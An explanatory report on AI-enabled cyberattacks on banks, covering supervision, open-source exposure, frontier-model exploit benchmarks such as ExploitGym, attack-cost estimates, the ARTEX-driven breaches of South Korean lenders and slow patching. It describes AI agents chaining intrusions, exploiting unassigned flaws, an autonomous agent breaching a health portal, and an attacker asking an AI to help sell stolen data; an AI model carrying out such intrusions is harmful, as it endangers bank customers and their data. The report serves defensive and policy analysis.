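# Protecting banks from AI-enabled cyberattacks: supervisory rules, information sharing and open-source security tools

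## How do banks keep their systems secure, and who checks that they do?

Bank cybersecurity means keeping intruders out of the computers that hold deposits and move payments, and keeping deposit and payment services running when an intruder gets in. Banks do most of this work themselves. Public authorities set requirements and inspect the results, partly because a bank bears only some of the cost when its payments stop. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that private incentives alone are too weak to produce enough security. The subject became more urgent in 2026, when frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, became able to find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks.

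### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. PHP2Shell, the name for two flaws that became known in October 2026, went through the usual stages, but not in the usual order. PHP is a programming language that a large part of the web uses. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, classes both flaws as critical and as "remote code execution", meaning that an outsider could run their own commands on someone else's web server.

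A flaw can be discovered more than once. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts PHP2Shell among the flaws that AI discovered, but *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known of the bug for two years. A flaw that neither the maker nor the public knows about is a zero-day. Defenders have no repair for it and usually no reason to look for it. The flaw in cPanel, a control panel that web-hosting companies use, is a clearer example. *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (Webhosting.today, 2026) reports that the head of one such company confirmed that attackers were trying to exploit it from 23 February 2026, about 64 days before any public warning or repair existed.

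Well-meaning people who find a software flaw normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and publish the flaw once a patch (a software change that removes the flaw) is ready. In the case of PHP2Shell, attackers exploited the flaw before a patch was ready.

Attackers needed an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that mass activity began shortly after their release. Activity often surges after a patch because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Attackers also had a shortcut in this case, because working demonstrations were already appearing around the release on 21 October, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026).

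How much harm followed is still in dispute. Attempts take almost no effort, so a wave of them is weak evidence of break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had exploited the flaws but that mass attacks had yet to appear. Ferreira, however, wrote on 4 November that the exploit was ravaging servers. A month later, Irei asked whether the profession had overreacted.

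IT Finanzmagazin's *PHP2Shell-Sicherheitslücken bedrohen weiterhin auch Banken und Finanzdienstleister* (2026) reports that banks were among those at risk from the PHP2Shell flaws, but describes the picture as "more complex" than that. After a patch is released, a bank must still close the flaw in its own systems, a process called remediation. Staff find out where they run the affected software and how exposed each copy is. They may shield it temporarily, for instance with a filter that blocks malicious requests. Then they test the patch, obtain approval and install it, sometimes on a few machines first so that a faulty patch affects few customers.

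The Basel Committee's *Information and communication technology (ICT) risk management* (2026) surveys banking authorities in 16 jurisdictions. In 13 of the 15 that answered the question about undoing system changes, banks require a written and tested plan for doing so, at least for the riskier changes. Banks in all the surveyed jurisdictions also have a separate procedure for emergencies. These measures don't help with software so old that its maker no longer issues patches, and Arghire notes that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

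### What a bank runs

Finding the affected software sounds like the easy step. It is often hard, because of how banks have built their systems over the decades.

A bank's central system is the core banking system, the ledger that records who owns what. Many older banks run it on mainframes, which are large central computers, using programs written in COBOL, a language from around 1960. Authorities told the Basel Committee that banks struggle to hire people with these skills, and bankers told it that old systems make changes slower and more complex. Newer layers around the core include mobile apps, fraud detection, programs from outside vendors, and cloud services, which are computing power and storage that the bank rents in someone else's data centre.

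An outside supplier whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once is called a critical third party. Suppliers also have suppliers of their own, which banks often cannot trace. Even within their own systems, banks find it difficult to identify every machine and program that a service such as card payments depends on. Many keep several inventories, which different teams manage separately.

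Nearly all of this uses open-source components, which are pieces of software whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. PHP and the Linux operating system are examples. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) examined 947 commercial codebases (a codebase is all the code behind a product) and found open source in 98% of them, with an average of 1,180 components per application.

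Black Duck sells tools for finding such components, and its sample covers 17 industries, with software companies the largest group, so the figures do not measure banks. Still, the Basel Committee also found that open source is common in banks. Automated scans of declared components in the same Black Duck audits found only 84% of the total, which may matter more than the headline figures. The rest came in other ways, such as through a supplier's code or snippets that developers copied by hand, and took deeper analysis to find. At that rate, a bank that relied on the declared list would miss about one component in six. Participants at a Basel Committee industry event suggested requiring suppliers to disclose a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software.

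If hundreds of banks use the same component, one flaw exposes all of them at the same time. Adrian and colleagues see this as the main danger of AI, because they expect familiar kinds of attack to hit many institutions within a short period. That is a form of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the whole financial system stops working properly.

### Who does the checking

Banks first check their own security. Many use a model called "three lines of defence", in which the people who run the systems manage the risk, a separate risk department challenges their work, and internal auditors examine both. The board of directors approves the policies and the budget.

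The next check comes from supervisors, the public authorities that oversee individual banks, such as the European Central Bank (ECB) and the US Federal Reserve. Their inspectors visit a bank, read its policies, verify the supporting documents and test a sample of its controls. Between visits, supervisors collect audit reports and questionnaires. Every jurisdiction in the Basel Committee's survey also requires banks to report serious technology incidents. Some authorities arrange threat-led penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a bank's live systems that copy the methods of real attackers.

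Full inspections take a long time, so BaFin, the German supervisor, has created a division for shorter "IT spotlight" inspections. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026) reports this change. The paper, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compares what authorities in eleven jurisdictions did after the AI announcements of April 2026.

Much of what supervisors look for is called operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep critical services running through a disruption and to restore them afterwards. Other authorities also have a say in it.

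| Kind of authority | Examples | Main audience | A step in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | ECB; Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Individual banks | ECB letter to bank chief executives, 7 July |
| System-wide authority | European Systemic Risk Board | Authorities and firms across a financial system | Warning on systemic cyber risk from frontier AI, 25 June |
| Cyber agency | UK National Cyber Security Centre; US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The whole economy or government | UK call for defenders to prepare for frontier AI, 30 March |
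| International standard setter | Basel Committee; Financial Stability Board (FSB) | National authorities | FSB consultation on sound practices for adopting AI |

The Bank of England both supervises individual banks and monitors the financial system as a whole. In 2016, two international bodies, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures and the International Organization of Securities Commissions, published joint guidance on cyber resilience for payment and settlement systems. The IMF reviews how well countries supervise their financial sectors but does not supervise banks itself.

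### Rules, expectations and guidance

The documents these bodies publish differ in force. Some are legally binding. The main example is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which banks and other financial firms in the EU have had to comply with since January 2025. A rule binds only those it covers. CISA's deadline of 3 May 2026 for fixing the cPanel flaw, for example, applied to US federal agencies, though a bank could treat it as a strong hint to fix the flaw quickly.

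A supervisory expectation is a supervisor's statement of what it wants to see, usually in a letter or circular, such as the ECB's July letter. The letter creates no new law, but the ECB also inspects banks and can ask why nothing has changed. Voluntary guidance has no such follow-up. In June 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British group of banks and authorities, published advice on frontier AI. It expected remediation times to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours, but no firm has to meet those times. The Basel Committee's principles and the technical standards of bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also do not bind banks directly, although national authorities often draw on them when they write their own rules.

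Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities mostly responded to frontier AI by reinforcing existing frameworks through letters, speeches, warnings and working groups, and wrote few new requirements. That may well be sensible, since existing rules already cover so much. But it makes the number of official documents a poor measure of how much banks have had to change.

### Three things called "open"

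Proposals for defending banks often use the word "open", and people mean at least three things by it.

Banks depend on open-source components such as PHP. Anyone can read the code, including attackers looking for flaws and people who want to fix them. Open-source security tools are defensive programs whose code is also public. Suricata, for example, monitors network traffic for signs of an intrusion. A bank decides whether to use such a tool, but many of its open-source components come inside other people's products without the bank choosing them.

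Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Crisanto and colleagues, who call these open source models, point out that publication is largely irreversible, that users can remove the safety measures, and that developers cannot monitor what happens on a private machine.

An argument for one kind of openness may fail for another. In April 2026 Rob Thomas, a senior vice-president at IBM, objected to tight limits on access to a powerful model and wrote that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment", as quoted in American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. This is persuasive for a software component, since more readers can find and fix more flaws, but incomplete for model weights, because publishing them also gives attackers the model.

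A single task can involve all three. *AI and Open Source in Financial Services* (Carter and Ellison, 2026) describes how banks can run open models in isolation on their own systems to write fixes for software flaws.

### How the matter reached finance ministers

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public and at first shared it with about 40 companies so they could look for flaws in their own systems.

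The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury at short notice. Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about the whole system and not just continuing the administration's separate quarrel with Anthropic. Those sources were anonymous, but the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

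The following week, finance ministers and central bankers came to Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. On the eve of the meetings, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that the global monetary system was not prepared for the risks, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, on "a very serious challenge for all of us". It also reports that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said she did not think a governance framework for such models existed. That article describes Mythos as dominating the discussions, while Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reports that the war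 in the Middle East still came first.

Many of these officials were relying on Anthropic's account. Several European regulators and executives told reporters that they had not been able to try the model, and one bank executive said it was too early to know how serious the threat was. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the model, cautioned that the simulated networks it used had no active defenders. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, which had access to the model, told analysts that it "shows a lot more vulnerabilities need to be fixed".

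Authorities can respond by tightening the rules for banks, extending rules to the banks' technology suppliers, influencing who gets the strongest AI models, and helping banks and agencies share what they know about attacks. Banks can also adopt open-source security tools, which cost nothing to license, and authorities can support them in doing so.

Each response can be judged by whether it reduces the number of successful attacks, limits the damage from those that succeed, or speeds recovery. A measure can do one of these well and contribute nothing to the others. Faster patching reduces the number of successful attacks. Dividing a network into sealed sections reduces the maximum damage that one breach can do, which Adrian and colleagues call the "blast radius". Backups that nobody can alter speed recovery, and most jurisdictions in the Basel Committee's survey already have rules or guidance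 on them.

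## What has frontier AI changed for people who attack banks?

To steal from a bank through its computers, an attacker has to find a way in, exploit it, move from the first machine to others that hold something valuable, and take the data or money. Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain. Every step used to need skilled people, who are scarce. In 2026 AI models completed entire chains on test networks, and in late September someone began using AI tools to break into South Korean lenders one after another.

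Good evidence shows that attacks have become cheaper and that one person can now run many at once. The evidence that AI has given attackers new ways into banks is much weaker.

### Whole attacks on test networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on 95 "capture the flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which a model has to find and use a planted flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a pass rate of 68.6% at the expert level, higher than any model before it. A few weeks later a second company, OpenAI, released a model with similar ability, GPT-5.5, which reached 71.4%.

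A single exercise doesn't test whether a model can carry out a whole break-in, so the institute also runs models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which include stealing login details from a browser, exploiting a web application and securing lasting access. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies charge for models by the token.) Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, and GPT-5.5 later did so too, though each succeeded in only some of its attempts.

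Arithmetic helps explain why full takeovers appeared so suddenly. If a model has a 90% chance of getting through each step, its chance of getting through 32 steps in a row is about 3% (0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times). At 98% per step, it is about 52%. Real attacks are messier, since steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. Aldasoro and colleagues likewise say the turning point comes when a model can reliably link steps together and adapt them to the target with little human help.

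Cyberattacks suit AI because they follow a fairly standard order, and each stage produces error messages, logs and code that a model can read. The model learns at once whether a step worked. Few office tasks give such quick and clear feedback. Defenders get the same benefit when they use a model to look for holes in their own systems.

The test networks had no active defenders and no alarms, which is a serious shortcoming when applying the results to banks. A model can do well under those conditions by trying a hundred things until one works, but the same behaviour might expose it early on a well-monitored bank network. The results are therefore better evidence of what could happen to a poorly monitored company than to a large bank with security staff on duty at night. The institute's other range, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial site, resembles a bank's systems even less.

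### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Many software flaws merely crash a program. Turning such a crash into control over a machine has long required specialists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents can do this. An agent here is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the output.

The test has 898 known flaws in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome and related browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. Banks commonly use Linux and some of the other targets, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to make the target machine run code that the machine should have blocked. As proof,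 the agent had to fetch a secret that only such code could reach. A second AI system checked that the agent had used the intended flaw rather than an easier route.

Wang and colleagues first switched off modern systems' standard defences, such as shuffling a program's memory layout so that attackers cannot predict it. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Working exploits out of 898, defences off | Still working with defences on |
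|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded with about one flaw in six, and Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company, with about one in sixty. The standard defences stopped more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and every exploit from four of the seven models. That is encouraging for a bank that keeps its systems up to date, but much less so for one with old servers without these protections enabled.

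The ranking is an imperfect measure of skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor because it often dismissed flaws early as impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, refused 23. Academics designed the test, but the paper has co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic also helped run the Mythos Preview trials, which used slightly different instructions. The gap between the top two models is therefore less certain than the gap between them and the rest.

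These results underestimate the models' abilities in some ways. Each agent had only one attempt per flaw, and some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress within 30 minutes. The agents also found flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a flaw other than the one it was given. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks, 90 of them through a different flaw.

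Anthropic and OpenAI switched off their safety filters for the researchers, but a criminal would face them. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of tasks the filters stopped it before it ran any commands. This result applies to someone who makes ordinary requests through OpenAI's own service. Wang and colleagues did not test what a determined person could achieve by disguising the purpose of their requests.

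By the paper's estimates, GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task, successful or not. Spread over its 120 successes, the total comes to about $260 per working exploit. If the same spending had produced only the 21 exploits that survived the standard defences, each would have cost closer to $1,500. Either amount is small compared with the wages of a specialist who might need days or weeks for the same work. Cheap exploits also add to the danger in the days after a patch comes out, when attacks tend to surge, as they did with PHP2Shell.

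These results are from spring 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the counts are best read as a minimum for what the leading models can now do.

### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate the price of a complete attack by multiplying the number of tokens it would use by what cloud companies charged per token in mid-2026. They assume it would use about 100 million tokens, which was also the budget for each attempt on the institute's 32-step network.

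| Model | Estimated computing cost of one attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.5 | About a fifth of that, or $1,000–$2,000 |
| Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50–$100 |

Each model's cost is a range because reasoning and writing cost more than reading, and the mix of the two varies with the work.

The comparison in the bottom row appears to assume that every model uses the same number of tokens, and it gives the price of an attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The price of a successful break-in is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $100 a run and succeeds once in 50 runs costs $5,000 per break-in, the same as a model that costs $5,000 a run and never fails. Nobody has published success rates for cheap models against real banks. The estimate also doesn't account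 for the risk of detection, though each failed run gives the bank another chance to notice the attack. It covers only computing and leaves out other expenses, such as renting servers, buying stolen passwords and finding a buyer for the data.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, in the top row, only to selected partners, so most criminals could not have bought an attack with it at any price. Realistically, they could choose only cheaper models or stronger ones with safety filters.

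Even so, a fall from thousands of dollars to hundreds could change which banks are worth attacking. A criminal who spends $10,000 on an attempt needs a victim with a lot to steal. At $100 an attempt, it may be worth trying dozens of small lenders with a few thousand customer records each. Aldasoro and colleagues note that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. If AI cuts the cost of finding it, attackers may gain more than defenders, even if both adopt the technology at the same speed.

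### The attacks on South Korean lenders

South Korean financial firms began to report thefts of customer data on Thursday 1 October 2026. By the following Monday, seven firms had reported thefts, according to *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026). Three of them, Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, are among the country's largest commercial banks. The others were Busan Bank, Yegaram Savings Bank, Welcome Savings Bank and the finance company Hyundai Capital.

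The thefts are known to have affected more than 67,000 people, nearly all of them at Shinhan and Yegaram. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) gives about 25,000 customers for Shinhan, 119 for KB Kookmin and 89 for Hana. Yegaram reported about 40,000, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). KB Kookmin and Hana are two of the country's biggest banks, so their low numbers suggest either that the attacker reached only minor systems there or that the banks cut the intrusion short.

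Other counts of the victims differ because they include different groups of banks. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, counts nine or more banks, including some that were only targets and some that local media had named without confirmation. The US security company CrowdStrike, which investigated the campaign, said the total remained unconfirmed.

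Park reports that the attacker repeatedly probed less protected entry points, including systems for employees, outside contractors and loan agents, rather than the central systems. According to Coker, the attacker broke into a service at one bank that lets brokers check the progress of loan applications, and a system at another that supports employees who work on mobile devices. The breach of the broker service is consistent with the leaked data, which included annual incomes and loan limits along with names, contact details and resident registration numbers.

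Stolen passwords probably played a part as well. Park names credential stuffing as one of the likely techniques. An attacker takes usernames and passwords leaked from one service and automatically tries them on others, hoping that people have reused them.

Lee Eog-weon, chair of the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, said there was no sign that the attacker had taken anything that could be used directly to make unauthorised payments, but he could not rule out later scams. A caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as that person's bank. On 6 October the commission warned customers about fraudulent messages and loan offers.

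The breaches may also have unsettled depositors. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, a drop of roughly $15 billion. Fixed-term deposits fell by more than 2.7 trillion won after five months of growth. The timing suggests a link but proves little, because demand deposits fluctuate for many reasons and 30 September was also the end of a quarter. If frightened customers did move even part of that money, the attack spread its effects without affecting any payment system, which is one way an incident at a few banks can become a systemic risk.

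### Who did it, and with what

CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to Coker, CrowdStrike's researchers traced the attacks to a single internet address. The server was running ARTEX, an AI tool for breaking into networks, and had a folder that anyone could open, containing instructions in Chinese for the AI. Those instructions led the researchers to a second server, in Hong Kong, with more open folders and records of the attacker's sessions with an AI coding tool.

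CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, based on the Chinese origin of ARTEX and the language of the instructions. The origin of ARTEX is weak evidence, since anyone could download it. In one session the user asked for help with a CV and gave personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker, but *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company could not confirm the link. A man who answered a phone number from the CrowdStrike report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korean police were also considering whether an organised group was responsible.

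The attacker seems to have been an inexperienced data thief, since they left their working notes open to the public and asked an AI where people usually sell stolen Korean data. This is an inference from a few details, but it fits the view of Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, who told Park that AI lets criminals automate work that used to require specialised expertise.

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that companies use to find their own weak points. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one from a company such as Anthropic or DeepSeek. ARTEX then sets up several agents that handle different parts of the job, from surveying the target to breaking in. Older scanning programs could also search for known weaknesses automatically, but an agent can adjust its approach to what it finds and then move on to the next target without waiting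 for anyone.

The ARTEX code was publicly available when the attacks took place. A Chinese security engineer with the online name Autumn had published it earlier in 2026 on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. The page carried a notice that the tool was for learning and research and should not be used on live systems. In October, after the attacks, Autumn condemned the misuse, removed the code and announced that ARTEX would become closed-source and receive no more updates. The removal had little effect because Autumn could not withdraw the copies people had already made. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still giving copies to anyone who wanted one.

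According to Coker, ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI, for extra sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Headlines about the case mentioned Claude, and CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had asked Claude for help in selling the data. But Claude Code can also run other companies' models, and Wang and colleagues used it to test GLM-5.1. It is unclear from the public accounts how much of the work Anthropic's own models did.

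None of the other three models is in the class that alarmed finance ministers in April. GLM-5.1, a slightly older relative of one of them, produced only four working exploits in ExploitGym, and none with the standard defences on. Aldasoro and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Grok as examples for attacks costing $50 to $100. The South Korean attacker seems to have got by with cheap models, some months behind the strongest, because attacking those systems did not require better ones.

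### The same tool in other hands

ARTEX was also used outside South Korea. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a group the company calls Storm-3358 began using the tool against financial organisations in October. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number as a temporary label for a group it has not yet permanently named. Like the South Korean attacker, the group is after money, but they may not be the same people, because the campaign in South Korea was already under way in late September.

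Spies also use ARTEX. At the end of October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described attacks on several high-value targets by a group that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Cox reports that in November the FBI warned that attackers using ARTEX had targeted government, healthcare, telecommunications, legal, defence, semiconductor and financial organisations worldwide. Cox also reports that, according to the FBI, the tool can complete an intrusion within a few hours. Google's security researchers have seen attackers use several similar tools.

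These warnings show that ARTEX spread quickly from one kind of attacker to another, but they are less helpful on how much damage it did. An organisation that attackers "target" may have lost nothing, and public warnings are meant to make people act, so they tend to mention the fastest attack rather than the typical one. Microsoft and CrowdStrike also sell protection against the threats they describe, which is a reason to be careful with adjectives such as "unprecedented", though not to doubt that the attacks happened.

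### Old methods at a new speed

Sceptics argue that the fuss over AI distracts from the ordinary reasons attackers get into banks: reused passwords, staff accounts without a second check at login, and servers missing patches that came out long ago. In their view, these weaknesses already made banks unsafe before AI, and fixing them would make a bank reasonably safe from both human and AI intruders.

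Microsoft (2026) found that, up to March, attackers were using AI to write deceptive emails, translate, summarise stolen data and correct their own malicious code. AI saved them time, but people still chose the targets and decided when to strike. In May, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that intrusions at financial institutions by a person at the keyboard had risen by 43% worldwide over two years. The intruders had mostly got in through trusted accounts and online business software, where a stolen login was enough and they didn't need a frontier model to find a new flaw.

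The way the attacker got into the South Korean banks supports the sceptics. Reused passwords and neglected secondary systems were problems long before language models. Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won (about $92 million) on information security in the previous year, but too little of it seems to have protected the systems that brokers and contractors use. Nothing investigators have made public points to a zero-day or to an exploit that only a very capable model could have written. The banks might well have stopped the attacker with ordinary measures such as a second check at login, fewer services open to the internet and closer attention to what outside partners can reach.

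The scale of the case fits the sceptical view less well. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told reporters that AI had allowed "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time". Seven firms reported losses within five days. Park contrasts this with earlier large breaches in South Korea, in which attackers broke into the central systems of individual institutions. Trouble at several lenders in the same week is harder for a regulator to handle than repeated trouble at one lender, and harder for the public to dismiss. The case also closely matches what Adrian and colleagues at the IMF had expected from AI, which was familiar attacks reaching many institutions at almost the same time.

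A patient criminal with older tools might have been able to do the same, since credential stuffing and scanning for weak points were automated long before 2026. Nobody has published a comparison showing what the AI agents added, such as how many of the entry points an ordinary scanner would have found. The speed of the campaign and the attacker's apparent inexperience suggest, but do not prove, that the agents added a good deal.

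The dispute depends on what has been holding attackers back. AI changes little if the limit was the number of weak points, because attackers were already using most of them. But if the limit was skilled labour, there may be many weak points that nobody had tried, and cheap agents will now try them. The South Korean case favours the second explanation, because a broker's loan-tracking service is an obscure target, and attackers can afford to try obscure targets when agents cost very little to run.

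The supply of known flaws is growing too. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about ten flaws a day with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10 in the main US database from 2022 to 2025, and almost twenty a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. More people searching and more software to search would also push the number up. Defenders found many of these flaws, but attackers can read the same database. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups with links to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration. Unpatched flaws are an old problem, as sceptics say, but a bank that takes three weeks to install a patch has become easier to attack, even if it works as fast as it did five years ago.

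Breach statistics are not yet good enough to show how much of this is due to AI. Aldasoro and colleagues cite global data in which breaches rose sharply in 2025 and automated breaches became more common, but they warn that the data are incomplete and contain more information about the type of incident than about the tools used. Attackers do not report which software they used, and CrowdStrike could describe the models in the South Korean case only because the attacker had left the folders open. A more careful attacker using the same tools might have looked like any other intruder with stolen passwords.

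The sceptics' point about human control may not last either. The South Korean attacker was a person who used agents and decided what to do with the results. But in September, Australia said an autonomous OpenAI agent had breached a government health statistics portal in June, which Claims Journal describes as one of the first known cases of its kind. Insurers are already reviewing whether an AI system counts as an attacker under their policies and who pays when it causes a loss.

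The two sides disagree more about how soon banks should act than about what they should do. Stronger logins, quick patching and tighter control over partners' access would help against both human intruders and AI agents. South Korean authorities are also considering looser rules on network separation so that banks can use AI to defend themselves. If the sceptics are right, a bank can fix its weak points at the usual pace, starting with the most important systems. But if cheap AI agents are now trying to break into every system, the bank needs to attend to its minor systems at the same time.

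## Why do banks take so long to fix flaws they know about?

Installing a patch can take minutes, but first a bank has to find every copy of the affected software, check that the patch breaks nothing, and wait until the system can be taken offline. This preparation takes up most of the time a bank spends on a known flaw. It protects customers from outages, so a bank can't simply drop it. Meanwhile, people with AI tools are finding flaws faster than banks can fix them.

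### From warning to repair

A bank learns of a flaw from the software's supplier, a public database, a cyber agency or its own scans. These scans compare the software on each machine with lists of known flaws, so a bank that scans once a month may lose weeks before it starts working on a fix. Luxembourg's financial regulator found that firms it supervises often scan too rarely and fix flaws late, according to GRC Report's *AI Is Collapsing the Time Between Vulnerability & Attack, Luxembourg Regulator Warns*.

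Staff then look for every place where the software runs, which is slow when inventories are incomplete. FS-ISAC's *Updated Sector Risk Advisory* recommends an inventory current enough for decisions on the same day. (FS-ISAC is an organisation through which financial firms share information about threats.)

Next they judge how urgent the flaw is. Published flaws usually carry a severity score from 0 to 10, which rates the harm a flaw could do in general but doesn't account for where the bank runs the affected software. A 6 on the customer login page may therefore need fixing before a 10 on an isolated test machine. Scores can also mislead because AI models can combine several minor flaws into one serious route into a system, as firms told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for its 2026 review of frontier AI and cyber resilience. The firms also said that models produce many findings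 that are technically possible but hard to confirm, so experts have to sort the real ones from the rest.

If the software belongs to a supplier, the bank usually has to wait for the supplier's patch, which can take a long time. Crisanto and colleagues note that Anthropic reported more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Attackers may exploit a flaw in the meantime. In 2018 they first exploited a flaw 63 days after its patch on average, but Google now puts the average at about seven days before the patch, according to Capco's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*. A few zero-days that attackers used for months could lower that average a lot, so it is a poor guide to the typical flaw.

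Once the patch arrives, engineers install it on a copy of the system and run ordinary transactions through it. A patch that changes how a program formats a date or encrypts a connection can break another program that relied on the old behaviour. A change-approval board then reviews the test results, checks for clashes with other planned changes and asks how staff would reverse the patch. After that, engineers wait for a maintenance window, an agreed period when the system can go offline, often at night or on a weekend.

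Banks often deploy a fix in stages. If something fails, staff go back to the old version, which is fairly easy for a web server but much harder for a ledger. Once the new version has recorded an hour of payments, restoring the earlier copy of the ledger would erase those payments unless the bank can replay them. Finally, staff scan again to confirm that the flaw is gone.

### Old ledgers and payments that never stop

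Old core systems make testing especially slow, because few employees know which programs depend on which. Some banks' core systems have gone unpatched for years, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited in SecureWorld's *The AI Vulnerability Arms Race*. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*, Alexandra Mousavizadeh, who runs the research firm Evident, said big banks had told her they would need a year to produce the updates that Mythos made necessary. Another analyst told the newspaper that models like Mythos can read COBOL, so a system's age no longer hides its flaws very well.

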